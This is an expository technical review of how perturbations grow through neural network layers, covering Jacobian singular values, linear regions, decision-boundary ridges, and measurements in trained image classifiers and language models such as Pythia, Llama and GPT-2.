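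Most of the theory depends on the layers being independent. Independence makes a block's response perpendicular to the perturbation on average, lets squared errors add, and makes one average per layer enough. Training adjusts all the layers together, so what one block writes depends on what the others do with it. Fernando and Guitchounts observe that researchers have mostly applied this theory only to untrained networks, or have reduced the Jacobian to a single number. Training changes the growth exponents, so for a trained model the formulas are a baseline for comparison, and the growth itself has to be measured.

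## Trained image classifiers, where random noise and chosen noise behave differently

A wide random network stretches typical perturbations by about the same factor at every input. Training usually makes this growth less even. A classifier has to assign one class across large areas of its input space and then switch to another over a short distance, so growth depends on the input and the perturbation's direction.

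### Growth is strongest where the classes meet

Storm and colleagues mapped this unevenness, first on a toy problem of 40,000 points in a plane, divided into two classes by a circle. They trained fully connected tanh networks of various widths and depths to output 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with at least 98% accuracy. They computed the maximal growth exponent at each point of the plane from the product of the layer Jacobians.

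Large positive exponents form a ridge along the circular boundary between the two classes. In deep networks, perturbations on the ridge grow most in the direction perpendicular to it, towards the other class. The second singular value shrinks exponentially with depth, so perturbations along the boundary die out.

Adding layers sharpens the ridge, but the total stretch on it levels off. According to Storm and colleagues, it levels off because the network must turn the small distance between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary into an output difference of about 1, which takes the same total stretch with 10 layers as with 50.

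The ridges fade as the hidden layers get wider. A wide network can spread its inputs over so many dimensions that the output layer alone can separate them. When Storm and colleagues left the hidden weights random and trained only the output weights, the error fell as they widened the network, but full training still gave better results.

They then trained a network with 16 layers of 20 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and reached 98.88% accuracy. Typical digits had small or negative exponents. Inputs with larger exponents had a higher error rate, and predictions for them were more uncertain across ten networks with different starting weights. When they gradually changed a 9 towards a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary and fell again beyond it.

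### Linear prediction on a ridge and away from it

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, derive the exact shape of a ridge in a simple case. The two classes are round Gaussian clouds of equal size and spread, and the network is the best possible one for squared error with targets 1 and −1, the same training goal as in the toy problem. Its output is

output = tanh(α·r/2)

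where r is the input's signed distance from the boundary and α is the distance between the cloud centres divided by the variance of each cloud. The table measures distance in units of 1/α and applies the linear prediction to steps towards the boundary or, from the boundary itself, across it.

| Starting point | Slope per unit | Largest step for a 10% error | Predicted change for a step of 5 | Actual change |
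|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the boundary | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.99 |
| 5 units away | 0.013 | 0.2 | 0.066 | 0.99 |
| 10 units away | 0.00009 | 0.2 | 0.0005 | 0.013 |

The linear range is widest on the boundary, where growth is strongest, because the output curve there is steep but almost straight. From 5 units away, the linear prediction of how much a step to the boundary changes the output is 15 times too small. From 10 units away, the relative error is even larger, but it hardly matters because the output barely changes. The Jacobian at a typical input correctly predicts that small perturbations have little effect, but it does not show the region of strong growth further away.

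The ridge also depends on which output one measures. Panahi and colleagues show that when the training goal on the same clouds is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the best logit (the score before conversion to a probability) is α·r. Its growth exponent is the same everywhere and the linear prediction is exact for a step of any size, while the probability computed from it still has a ridge. Real images are not round Gaussian clouds, but the example is a reason to apply linear predictions to logits instead of probabilities.

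Panahi and colleagues also qualify the idea that ridges mark decision boundaries. With three classes, growth in the probabilities can be at a local minimum on the boundary between two of them, near the point where all three meet. In hidden layers, strong growth can occur in directions that don't affect the output. In a small network they trained on two interlocking crescents of points, hidden-layer stretch was larger at 19.2% of the test points than at the nearest point on the boundary. Fine-tuning with a penalty on this kind of growth reduced the share to 0.12% and barely changed accuracy.

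In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) trained two neural ODEs on the crescents and added a penalty for large maximal exponents to try to limit the growth of perturbations. Neural ODEs are the continuous version of networks with skip connections, with many tiny steps in place of layers. When the penalty covered all the steps, the exponents fell almost everywhere, but the decisions hardly changed because the final linear layer made up for the smaller stretch.

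When the penalty covered only the early steps, the ridge blurred and the band of uncertain predictions around the boundary widened, but the models still separated the classes. Kuehn and Wöhrer argue that this makes the models more robust, because a small change to an input is less likely to cause a confident error. They leave image classification to future work.

### Random noise fades

The maximal exponent describes the most sensitive direction. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) tested random directions instead, in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, to 92.45% accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They then added Gaussian noise 10% as long as the input to one layer, and measured the resulting change in each later layer relative to the size of the activations there. This relative change shrank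 rapidly from layer to layer.

Their explanation starts with a single matrix, which typically stretches random noise by its root mean square singular value. It can stretch the activation vector by more if that vector lies largely along directions with large singular values. The relative size of the noise therefore changes by the factor

(root mean square singular value) / (stretch of the activation vector)

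Training makes this factor smaller. In the trained VGG-19, the stretch of the activations relative to the matrix's overall size was much greater than in a random network, especially from the eighth layer onwards. This relative stretch was lower in a network trained on randomly shuffled labels than in one trained on the true labels.

Arora and colleagues also measured how far the response to noise departs from linearity. They bound this departure, as a share of the later activations, by a constant times the relative size of the noise where it enters, and report that the constant is small. But a small constant does not guarantee an accurate linear prediction, because the noise can shrink too. If noise starts at 10% of the activations and shrinks to 2% in a later layer, a departure of 1% of that layer's activations is half the effect. The bound was enough for their purpose, which was to show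 that errors from compressing a layer do little damage later.

### Chosen noise grows

Adversarial perturbations are small input changes that an attacker chooses to make a classifier fail. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) measured how much these perturbations changed the activations at each layer of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, relative to the original activations. They used 30 attacked images in which no pixel had changed by more than 16 brightness levels. The adversarial perturbation grew through the layers and ended up far larger than the change from Gaussian noise.

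Attempts to clean the images show that a perturbation's direction matters more than its size. On a larger test set, attacks of this strength reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 14.4%. A denoiser trained to restore the original pixels removed more than 60% of the average pixel change, but accuracy was still only 13.8% because the layers amplified what was left. A second denoiser, trained to restore the classifier's logits, raised accuracy to 69.2%. Its images differed more from the originals in pixel values than the attacked images did, but the change at the top layer was close to that from random noise.

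The same singular values can make random noise shrink and chosen noise grow relative to the activations. For example, a linear map on 1,000 dimensions might stretch ten directions tenfold, halve the other 990, and make the activation vector four times as long. A random perturbation has about 1% of its squared length in the ten stretched directions, so it grows by a factor of 1.12. If it starts at 10% of the activation vector's length, it ends at 2.8%. A perturbation of the same size along a stretched direction grows tenfold and ends at 25%.

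The more dimensions the input has, the less likely random noise is to line up with a direction the network is sensitive to. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a random perturbation typically has about 1/28 of its length along any given direction. An attacker can use the gradient to find a sensitive direction. The simplest attack computes the gradient of the loss once, then shifts every pixel up or down by the same amount, choosing the sign that should increase the loss if the loss is linear. Liao and colleagues note that repeating the step with new gradients usually causes more errors, so the first gradient is useful but does not give the best direction over the whole perturbation.

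Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, measured the growth of chosen perturbations in networks of different depths, using photographs of food in 101 classes. In ResNet18, an 18-layer network with skip connections, the perturbation grew about 747-fold from input to output, which Kent converts to an exponent of 0.368 per layer. However, Kent divides every length by the square root of the number of dimensions, and the output has far fewer dimensions than the image. If the images had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, the length without this division grew only about 19-fold, an exponent of 0.16 per layer.

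Kent also trained convolutional networks without skip connections. The table gives the change in output divided by the change in input, in Kent's units, for the 32-channel versions.

| Layers | Untrained, random inputs | Trained, food photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2,144 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 |

From 2 to 32 layers, the ratio rises 146-fold in the untrained networks but only about fivefold in the trained ones. Among the trained ResNets it barely rises, from 781 with 18 layers to 847 with 152. These figures suggest that, after training, the total stretch depends much more on the task than on depth, as it does on the ridges that Storm and colleagues describe, although Kent stresses that deeper networks are more vulnerable. The exponent per layer can mislead because it is about eight times smaller for ResNet152 than for ResNet18, even though an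 attacker can change the output of either by about the same amount.

Despite the strong growth, the response was not obviously nonlinear. When Kent varied the size of the attack by three orders of magnitude, the ratio of output change to input change stayed relatively stable. This is weaker evidence of linearity than a test of one fixed Jacobian, because Kent searched for a new perturbation at each size and compared only lengths.

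### How large are the linear regions of a ReLU network?

Inputs that activate the same units in a ReLU network form a region within which the linear prediction is exact. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) measures sensitivity by the size of the Jacobian within a region, which shows how much small perturbations grow, and by the number of times the region changes as the input moves, which shows how soon the linear prediction stops being exact.

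Early theory suggested that the linear regions of deep networks might be tiny. Each layer can split every region the previous layers made, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. One construction produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 units, or over a million teeth from 64 units. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, showed that such networks are very unusual. Small random changes to the weights of a sawtooth network destroy most of its teeth. In a randomly initialized network, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units, however they are arranged in layers.

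The reason is that a unit creates a new region boundary only where its input crosses its threshold. With ordinary weights, this input changes at a moderate rate along the line and does not swing back and forth over a wide range, so each unit adds only a few crossings. The distance from an input x to the nearest region boundary is

the smallest value, over all units, of |z(x) − b| / |∇z(x)|

where z(x) is the unit's input, b its threshold and ∇z(x) the gradient of z with respect to the network's input. The gradient measures growth up to that unit, so strong growth does shrink the regions. Depth alone need not, if the initial weights keep growth in check.

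Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST and measured the distance from an input to the nearest boundary between linear regions. During training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For three layers of 64 units, this is between 0.002 and 0.008, which is small if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The number of regions along a line fell slightly early in training and then recovered.

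*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) extended the count to more dimensions. In a plane through the input space, a network with N units has about N²/2 regions before training, again regardless of depth. A network with 192 units has roughly 18,000, far below the theoretical maximum. Training changed the number little, even when the task was to memorize random data.

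The regions are far larger than the exponential counts implied, but they are still small, and they shrink as networks get bigger. Linear prediction can still work across boundaries, because crossing one switches only one unit. In the earlier random 32-layer ReLU network, switching about 42 units caused an error of about 12%. The distance to the nearest boundary is therefore a very cautious estimate of the linear range.

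Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, corrected a related claim about growth, that a random ReLU network makes a curve of inputs exponentially longer with depth. They proved that with the standard initial weights (variance 2 divided by the number of incoming connections), the expected length shrinks slightly. If the input and output have equal dimensions, the expected ratio of output to input length is approximately

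exp(−(5/8) · (sum of 1/width over the hidden layers))

up to a constant close to 1. For 32 hidden layers of 100 units, this is 0.82.

They traced the earlier claim partly to a missing factor of 2 in a published theorem. For wide layers with standard weights, the misprinted lower bound grows as 1.41 to the power of the depth, but the correct one shrinks as 0.71 to the power of the depth, so it is not evidence of growth. Other examples of exponential growth used unrealistically large weights. The correction applies to ReLU networks and does not affect the chaotic phase of tanh networks. Because it concerns growth averaged over random weights, it does not rule out a few strongly stretched directions, and neither do the noise experiments.

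More recent work studies where the region boundaries lie. Patel and Montúfar, in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), define a local density of boundaries around the data and prove a bound relating it to how much the network's output varies over the input space. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) reports Humayun and colleagues' finding that, late in training, the regions migrate away from the data points and towards the decision boundary. Hanin and Rolnick's roughly constant counts are compatible with this, since boundaries can move without changing in number. If they do move this way, a Jacobian computed at a training image should become accurate over a wider neighbourhood. Language models also have flat areas, which researchers call stable regions, with steep changes between them.

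## Perturbation growth measured in Pythia, Llama, OLMo and Gemma

In trained image classifiers, the total growth of a perturbation depends more on the task than on the number of layers. Similarly, in two small language models, training greatly increases how much each layer amplifies a perturbation in its most sensitive direction, but changes the total growth across all layers far less.

### Pythia before and after training

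Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers published checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. Farid used eleven checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and six of Pythia-160M, which has 12. Both series run from the random initial weights to the last training step. At each checkpoint, Farid ran the model on eight 16-token prompts and estimated the largest singular value of each layer's Jacobian and of the Jacobian of the full stack of layers. The perturbations could involve all 16 positions, so the estimates include growth through attention.

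The full Jacobian for 16 positions is inconveniently large to compute, so Farid used power iteration. This method starts with a random perturbation, then repeatedly multiplies it by the Jacobian and then by the Jacobian's transpose, rescaling it after each round. Each round multiplies the perturbation's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the perturbation turns towards the direction the Jacobian stretches most. After Farid's ten rounds, a component whose singular value is 20% below the largest has shrunk by about 99% relative to the component along the most stretched direction. The resulting estimate of the largest singular value can be slightly too low, but not too high.

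Before training, the relative growth exponent in Pythia-160M fell from 1.19 in the first layer to 0.39 in the last, with a mean of 0.59. Training raised the mean to 2.17, and it was still rising at the last checkpoint. In Pythia-70M, the mean rose from 0.75 to 2.32, after an early dip in the deepest layers. The exponent for the whole stack rose only from 0.45 to 0.58 in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-70M, it settled within the first 3% of training, while the exponents of the individual layers kept rising.

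Farid compares the two kinds of growth with a coherence ratio:

κ = ln(largest stretch of the whole stack) / (sum over layers of ln(largest stretch of the layer))

κ is 1 if the direction each layer stretches most comes out as the direction the next layer stretches most, and 0 if the stack as a whole stretches nothing. The table shows Farid's averages as stretch factors.

| Model | Whole-stack exponent | κ | Largest stretch of the whole stack | Product of the layers' largest stretches |
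|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, untrained | 0.87 | 0.67 | 185 | 2,400 |
| Pythia-70M, trained | 1.11–1.18 | 0.36 | about 1,000 | about 2 × 10⁸ |
| Pythia-160M, untrained | 0.45 | 0.52 | 220 | about 30,000 |
| Pythia-160M, trained | 0.58 | 0.22 | about 1,000 | about 5 × 10¹³ |

In the trained Pythia-160M, a typical layer stretches its most sensitive direction about 14-fold, compared with 2.4-fold before training. The 12 layers together stretch no direction by more than about 1,000-fold, whereas the total would be more than 10¹³ if each layer stretched the same perturbation 14-fold. The maximum stretch across all layers is about the same in the trained 6-layer model.

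These factors are absolute, and the norm of the residual stream also grows. Farid's averages imply that a perturbation along the most sensitive direction grew about 8-fold relative to the stream in the untrained Pythia-160M, and between 1.4-fold and 10-fold after training. The range for the trained model is wide because κ is rounded. However, the stream's norm is computed over all 16 positions, so a single position with very large activations could dominate it and hide relative growth elsewhere.

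### Why the layers' largest stretches do not multiply

A toy model with no alignment between layers reproduces the Pythia-160M figures. Each of its 12 layers multiplies most perturbations by 1.5 but stretches one special direction by a larger factor M, and the 12 special directions are perpendicular to each other. The stack therefore multiplies a perturbation along any special direction by M once and by 1.5 eleven times, or about 86·M overall.

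With M = 2.4, the largest stretch of the stack is about 210 and κ is 0.51. With M = 14, the largest stretch is about 1,200 and κ is 0.22. Each layer became almost six times as sensitive in its special direction, and the stack's largest stretch grew by about the same factor. The product of the layers' maxima counts the increase 12 times, which would be correct only if a single perturbation could be stretched along every layer's special direction.

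Farid interprets the fall in κ as a sign that the most stretched directions of consecutive layers became less aligned, but κ can also fall without any change in alignment. In the toy model, alignment is zero throughout, and κ falls only because M rises.

Fernando and Guitchounts found alignment at or near chance level in trained language models. They also measured it before and after training in OLMo 3 7B, a larger open model, and found that training increased it slightly. The overlap between the 64 leading directions of adjacent layers was exactly at chance level before training and about twice that after.

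A large increase can make training fail. Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, studied a small language model with 5 million parameters whose training reproducibly collapsed. As the gradients began to explode, the alignment between the Jacobians of adjacent layers rose, and the weight matrices concentrated their stretch in fewer directions. If each of L layers has a largest stretch of at least M, and the cosine between one layer's top output direction and the next layer's top input direction is at least a, they put the stretch of the whole stack at no less than

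(a·M)^L / a

The formula assumes that a fraction a of the output along one layer's most-stretched direction falls along the direction that the next layer stretches most. For two layers, it gives a strict lower bound. With three or more, contributions through other directions can cancel the main one, so the formula is only an estimate. It predicts exponential growth once a·M exceeds 1. For layers that stretch 14-fold, a cosine of about 0.07 would be enough, so the layers' norms are of little use for predicting growth across the stack unless their alignment is also known.

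### A few directions account for most of the stretch

The largest singular value describes one direction. Fernando and Guitchounts computed complete layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using activations from 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They multiplied the layer Jacobians and summarized the singular values σ of the product with its effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i · ln p_i), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

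Here p_i is direction i's share of the total squared stretch. The effective rank is k if k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and it is close to 1 if one singular value is much larger than all the others together.

The effective rank of the full product is 6.7 out of a possible 4,096 for Llama's 32 layers, and 5.9 for Gemma's 42 layers. In OLMo it fell from about 326 before training to 42 after, so the concentration comes mostly from training. The real drop is probably larger, because Fernando and Guitchounts kept only the 512 largest singular values as they multiplied the matrices. This caps the effective rank at 512 and affects high values much more than low ones.

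Effective rank compares directions with each other and does not measure how much each one grows. It therefore cannot establish Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that only about seven of Llama's input directions survive to the end of the network.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, report singular values of the Jacobian from the input embedding to the last hidden state, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. They used the instruction-tuned version of the same model and the prompt "The capital of France is". The largest singular value is 615, the second is 387, the 50th is 31, and the smallest is practically zero. The square of the 50th singular value is only about 1/390 of the square of the first, so the 50th direction hardly affects the effective rank, even though a perturbation along it grows 31-fold.

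The largest stretch, 615, corresponds to a growth exponent of 0.20 per layer over 32 layers. The total is of the same order as in the two trained Pythia models, but the comparison is loose because Islam and colleagues perturbed one position instead of 16, and absolute growth also depends on the length of each model's embedding vectors.

### Non-normal matrices and temporary growth

Fernando and Guitchounts attribute the low effective rank to the non-normality of the layer Jacobians. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the factor it is rescaled by. A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors (possibly complex). The singular values of a normal matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. A non-normal matrix can make some perturbations grow a lot even when all its eigenvalues are small.

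Take two numbers per layer and let every layer compute

(u, v) → (0.5·u + 4·v, 0.5·v)

A perturbation can grow before it shrinks, even though both eigenvalues are 0.5. Starting from (0, 1), it becomes (4, 0.5), then (4, 0.25), (3, 0.125) and (2, 0.06). Its length roughly quadruples at the first layer because v feeds into u. It later shrinks because v halves at every layer and so adds less and less to u. After ten layers, the length is down to 0.08. The growth is temporary here because every layer applies the same matrix. A transformer has a different matrix at each layer and only a few dozen layers, so the perturbation may never shrink.

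The example also shows how non-normality lowers the effective rank. The matrix's singular values are about 4.06 and 0.06, so its effective rank is almost exactly 1. Replacing the 4 with 0 leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but makes both singular values 0.5, which raises the effective rank to 2.

Fernando and Guitchounts did the same to the language models, multiplying the non-normal part of every layer's Jacobian by a constant and recomputing the effective rank of the product of the Jacobians. This is possible because any matrix, in a suitable set of perpendicular axes, has the form of the example, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal, zeros below and the non-normal part above.

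| Model | Non-normal part removed | Unchanged | Non-normal part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 56 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The same changes had almost no effect in the untrained OLMo. The trained pattern of the non-normal part matters as well as its size. Replacing that part with random numbers of the same total size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. The non-normal part also contributes to growth, since restoring it from zero increased the size of the product by several orders of magnitude.

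Non-normality does not explain all of the concentration, because the effective rank in Llama and Gemma is still only about 40 without it. The experiment also changes matrices only in a calculation and never runs the altered network, so it cannot show whether removing this structure would make the models worse at predicting text.

In Llama, the early layers' Jacobians are the most non-normal. Later Jacobians are closer to symmetric because the identity matrix from the skip connection makes up more of them. The blocks' own contributions are strongly non-normal at every depth.

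### Averaged Jacobians and single tokens

A product of layer Jacobians is the derivative of a network only if all of them come from the same input. Fernando and Guitchounts computed 1,000 Jacobians for each layer, one per text sample, and also averaged them. Their experiment on non-normality uses the averages, but they do not say whether they multiplied averages or single-sample Jacobians to get the headline figures of 6.7, 5.9 and 42. For Llama and Gemma, the experiment's values for the unchanged matrices are close to the headline figures, which suggests that those figures also come from averages. The match is weaker for OLMo, where the experiment gives 56 and the headline figure is 42.

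If the products do use averages, 6.7 is not the effective rank for any particular text. Averaging can raise or lower the effective rank. Ostrow and colleagues construct Jacobians that all have the same steeply falling singular values, but assign them to different directions at each input. The average of these Jacobians stretches all directions about equally, so its effective rank is far higher than that of any single Jacobian. Averaging lowers the effective rank if every Jacobian doubles one shared direction and rotates all the others at random, without changing their lengths. Each Jacobian then has a high effective rank, but the rotations cancel in the average and leave only the shared direction.

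Ostrow and colleagues also computed 768 exact Jacobians, from a middle layer to the last, in each of four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The singular values of the average Jacobian differed markedly from those of the individual Jacobians. These Jacobians link one token position to the next, so they contain no skip connection. Averaging may cause less distortion in Jacobians for a single position, because the skip connection adds the same identity matrix for every input and averaging leaves it unchanged.

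The singular values that Islam and colleagues report come from one prompt, without averaging. If the values between the 2nd and the 50th fall off smoothly, the effective rank for that prompt is roughly 10 to 20. This is a rough interpolation from three numbers, but it suggests that strong concentration occurs at individual inputs and is not just a result of averaging.

Another limitation is that Fernando and Guitchounts took each activation from a real text but computed the layer's Jacobian as if the token stood alone. A lone token always gives its full attention to itself, so a perturbation cannot change where the model attends or reach other positions. In a real text, the token would also attend to earlier tokens, which would usually reduce the weight of its own contribution. The products of these Jacobians therefore describe the path through a single position and exaggerate its attention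 to itself. The measurements by Farid and by Islam and colleagues are better evidence of how a perturbation grows in a real context.

### What each part of a layer does to a perturbation

Jaca and colleagues measured the parts of a layer separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and got qualitatively the same results in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

The feed-forward block, the small fully connected network in each layer, has a largest singular value above 1 throughout the model. Its mean squared singular value, which measures typical growth, is also above 1 in all but the first few layers. Both increase towards the end. Jaca and colleagues predicted the mean from only the sizes of the weight matrices and the average squared activations inside the block, using a formula much like those for random networks. The predictions closely matched the exact measurements, with the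 largest errors in the second and third layers, so a few averages are still enough to predict typical growth within one trained block.

A block with a stretch above 1 may still add only a small perturbation to the residual stream, because the block's input is normalized. If the stream's root mean square size is 10, normalization divides the perturbation by about 10 (leaving aside learned scale factors). A block that then stretches it 3-fold adds a response about 0.3 times as long as the original perturbation.

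Attention responds to a perturbation in two ways, since the perturbation changes both the vectors that attention mixes and the weights of the mixture. With X for the token vectors, A for the attention weights and W for the matrices that transform the mixed vectors, the change in the output is

δY = A·δX·W + δA·X·W

The term A·δX·W holds the attention weights fixed. Jaca and colleagues argue that it cannot stretch a perturbation more than W does, because each position receives a weighted average. This is true for each position separately, but if N positions all attend to the first token, attention copies a change in that token N times, and the total length of the perturbation grows by a factor of √N. This copying may explain part of the square-root growth with context length that they measured, without any position becoming more sensitive.

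The term δA·X·W describes changes in where the model attends. Fernando and Guitchounts's single-token Jacobians leave this term out. It is zero only if each position puts all its attention on one token. Jaca and colleagues measured how evenly attention was spread and found an entropy of 40% to 80% of the maximum, so the term was nonzero throughout the model.

Normalization counteracts this growth when a block also increases the norm of the residual stream. Normalization removes the part of the perturbation along the activation vector, but the skip connection still carries that part to later layers.

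The feed-forward blocks stretch perturbations most in the last layers, but Jaca and colleagues saw perturbations shrink there, so those layers' responses must partly oppose the perturbation. How much each block stretches a perturbation is therefore not enough to predict whether the whole layer lengthens or shortens it.

### Divergence from one generated token to the next

A tiny change to a prompt can make a model write a completely different answer, but this process is separate from growth across layers. Jaca and colleagues added small random perturbations to a prompt's embeddings and generated text by always choosing the highest-scoring token. In about 90% of the pairs of runs they compared, both runs first produced identical tokens. The distance between their hidden states could shrink while the tokens matched. Then the tokens differed at one step, and the texts quickly diverged.

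An exponential curve usually fitted this jump badly, so a Lyapunov exponent for generated tokens is hard to interpret. The timing of the jump depends on how close the scores of the two best candidate tokens are and on how much the layers amplify the perturbation. If the scores are nearly tied, even a perturbation that the layers shrink can change which token is chosen. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie in Llama and found that changes of less than 10⁻⁸ to the input embedding switched the top-scoring token back and forth.

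Attention to earlier tokens carries the perturbation to later ones. When Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. They also did not diverge for some intermediate attention windows, because the perturbed prompt left the window before any token had changed. With a large enough window, the runs diverged after a delay. The layers were the same in all these tests, so a growth exponent across layers cannot predict on its own when two generated texts will diverge.

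### The size of the remainder

None of these measurements gives the size of the remainder. Farid computed only derivatives, as did Fernando and Guitchounts, and Jaca and colleagues compared only the lengths of their finite perturbations.

Measuring the remainder requires a perturbation large enough to stand out from rounding errors. Islam and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic, perturbations smaller than about 10⁻¹⁰ typically left Llama's last hidden state exactly unchanged. This threshold was similar in all 4,096 singular directions, whether the singular value was 615 or practically zero. Just above the threshold, the output changed in jumps. In the most sensitive direction, a single measurement with a tiny perturbation gave a stretch factor of more than 900. The average of 100 runs with added noise was about 600, close to the true value.

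The paper concludes that sensitivity depends on the size of a perturbation rather than on the Jacobian, but its results support this only for very small perturbations. At a size of 0.1, perturbations along directions with larger singular values grew more, as the Jacobian predicts.

The Jacobians provide part of the information needed to estimate the remainder. As in the scalar model, later layers amplify each layer's error, and the product of their Jacobians gives the amplification. The size of each layer's error depends on its second derivatives, which none of these studies measured. A network with a largest stretch of 1,000 could therefore have a wide or very narrow linear range, depending on how strongly its layers curve around the input.

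## How far an activation can be moved before the linear prediction fails

Researchers test how far an activation in a trained language model can move before a linear prediction becomes inaccurate by moving it a known distance, running the remaining layers and comparing the new output with the old one.

### Plateaus around real activations in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, did this with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They gave it ten-token pieces of web text and changed the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token position. They measured the effect after the last layer and at the logits, the scores for the possible next tokens. For the logits they used KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

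In one version of the test, they rotated the activation vector in a random direction and kept its length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. At that angle, the perturbation is 2·sin 20° ≈ 0.68 times as long as the activation. When they started from an artificial activation drawn at random from a normal distribution, the output began to change immediately. They call the flat area around a real activation an activation plateau.

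Part of the flatness comes from measuring the effect with KL divergence. This divergence is zero when two distributions agree and is never negative, so its curve starts out flat for any smooth network. Even if the logits responded exactly linearly, shrinking a small perturbation to a quarter of its size would shrink the divergence to about a sixteenth. The contrast with artificial activations is therefore better evidence than the shape of any single curve. Heimersheim and Mendel also saw this contrast in the ordinary distance between late-layer activations, which does not have this built-in flatness.

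They then found that a real activation left its plateau earlier when moved towards the activation of an unrelated text than when moved towards a random point. This result has held up less well. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in the random baseline. Its direction was a random point minus the original activation, so moving along it also removed part of the original. They proposed a baseline that does not use the original activation. Heimersheim has since added a note to the first report that such baseline effects may explain most of the difference between the two directions, without withdrawing the finding of plateaus.

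### Sharper boundaries in larger and longer-trained models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked at what lies between two plateaus. They took two prompts, A and B, and recorded the activation of each after the first layer, at the last token position. They then ran the model on prompt A, replaced its activation with each of 50 points on the straight line from A's activation to B's, and measured how far the output of the last layer moved. In a linear network, this distance would be proportional to the distance moved along the line.

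They did this for 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. The output typically stayed close to A's at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed close to B's. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. In both families, the steepest part of the curve was steeper in larger models.

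The median curve also became steeper with training. In untrained OLMo models it was close to a straight line, and the steepening levelled off earlier in the smaller model. A steeper median curve could mean that more pairs of prompts have a boundary between them, or that each boundary is sharper. To separate the two, Janiak and colleagues mapped a plane through three activations in OLMo-7B at several stages of training. The map started as a smooth gradient and turned into distinct areas whose borders kept getting sharper.

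Some pairs of prompts have no visible boundary between them. In Qwen2-0.5B, the path from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line, as did two other pairs of similar prompts. The path from "the street was very" to "the street was in" had two flat parts and a jump. This suggests a linear prediction may work when the two inputs mean nearly the same thing. However, there were only six examples, and the contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. The test also compares lengths but not directions.

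Janiak and colleagues report similar curves for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, with Gemma as an exception.

### What a derivative taken on a plateau misses

A plateau is different from a linear range. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026) proposes defining the plateau of radius r around an activation as the connected set of activations that contains it and for which the output stays within r of the original output. By this definition, a linear network that shrinks every perturbation has very wide plateaus, even though its linear predictions are exact. Linear prediction is difficult when a flat area ends in a steep edge.

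A network with one number per layer can show the combination. Let every layer compute

h → h + 0.1·h·(1 − h)·(2h − 1)

The values 0 and 1 stand for two real activations, A and B, and every layer leaves both unchanged. Each layer has a slope of 0.9 at A and B, and 1.05 halfway between them. The table compares the effect of 32 such layers on a perturbation of A with the linear prediction from the Jacobian at A.

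| Size of the step from A (B is at 1) | Actual change after 32 layers | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 0.25 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.017 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.034 |

The linear prediction is 29 times too small for the full step from A to B. It is already about 30% too small for a step of 0.1, but that error is negligible compared with the difference between A and B. The Jacobian at A can therefore show that small changes have little effect, but it cannot predict the effect of replacing A with B. Perturbations shrink at A, where the growth exponent is −0.105, but grow at the midpoint, where it is +0.049, and the Jacobian at A does not capture that growth.

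Each layer of this network is close to linear, with a linear prediction error of at most 12.5% for any step from A towards B. These small errors build up to a large one over 32 layers because each layer moves values below one half slightly closer to A and values above it slightly closer to B. Testing linearity one layer at a time can therefore miss sharp boundaries in the whole network.

Derivatives do contain the jump if one takes them along the whole path. For a smooth network F, the exact change is

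F(B) − F(A) = (average of the Jacobian along the straight line from A to B)·(B − A)

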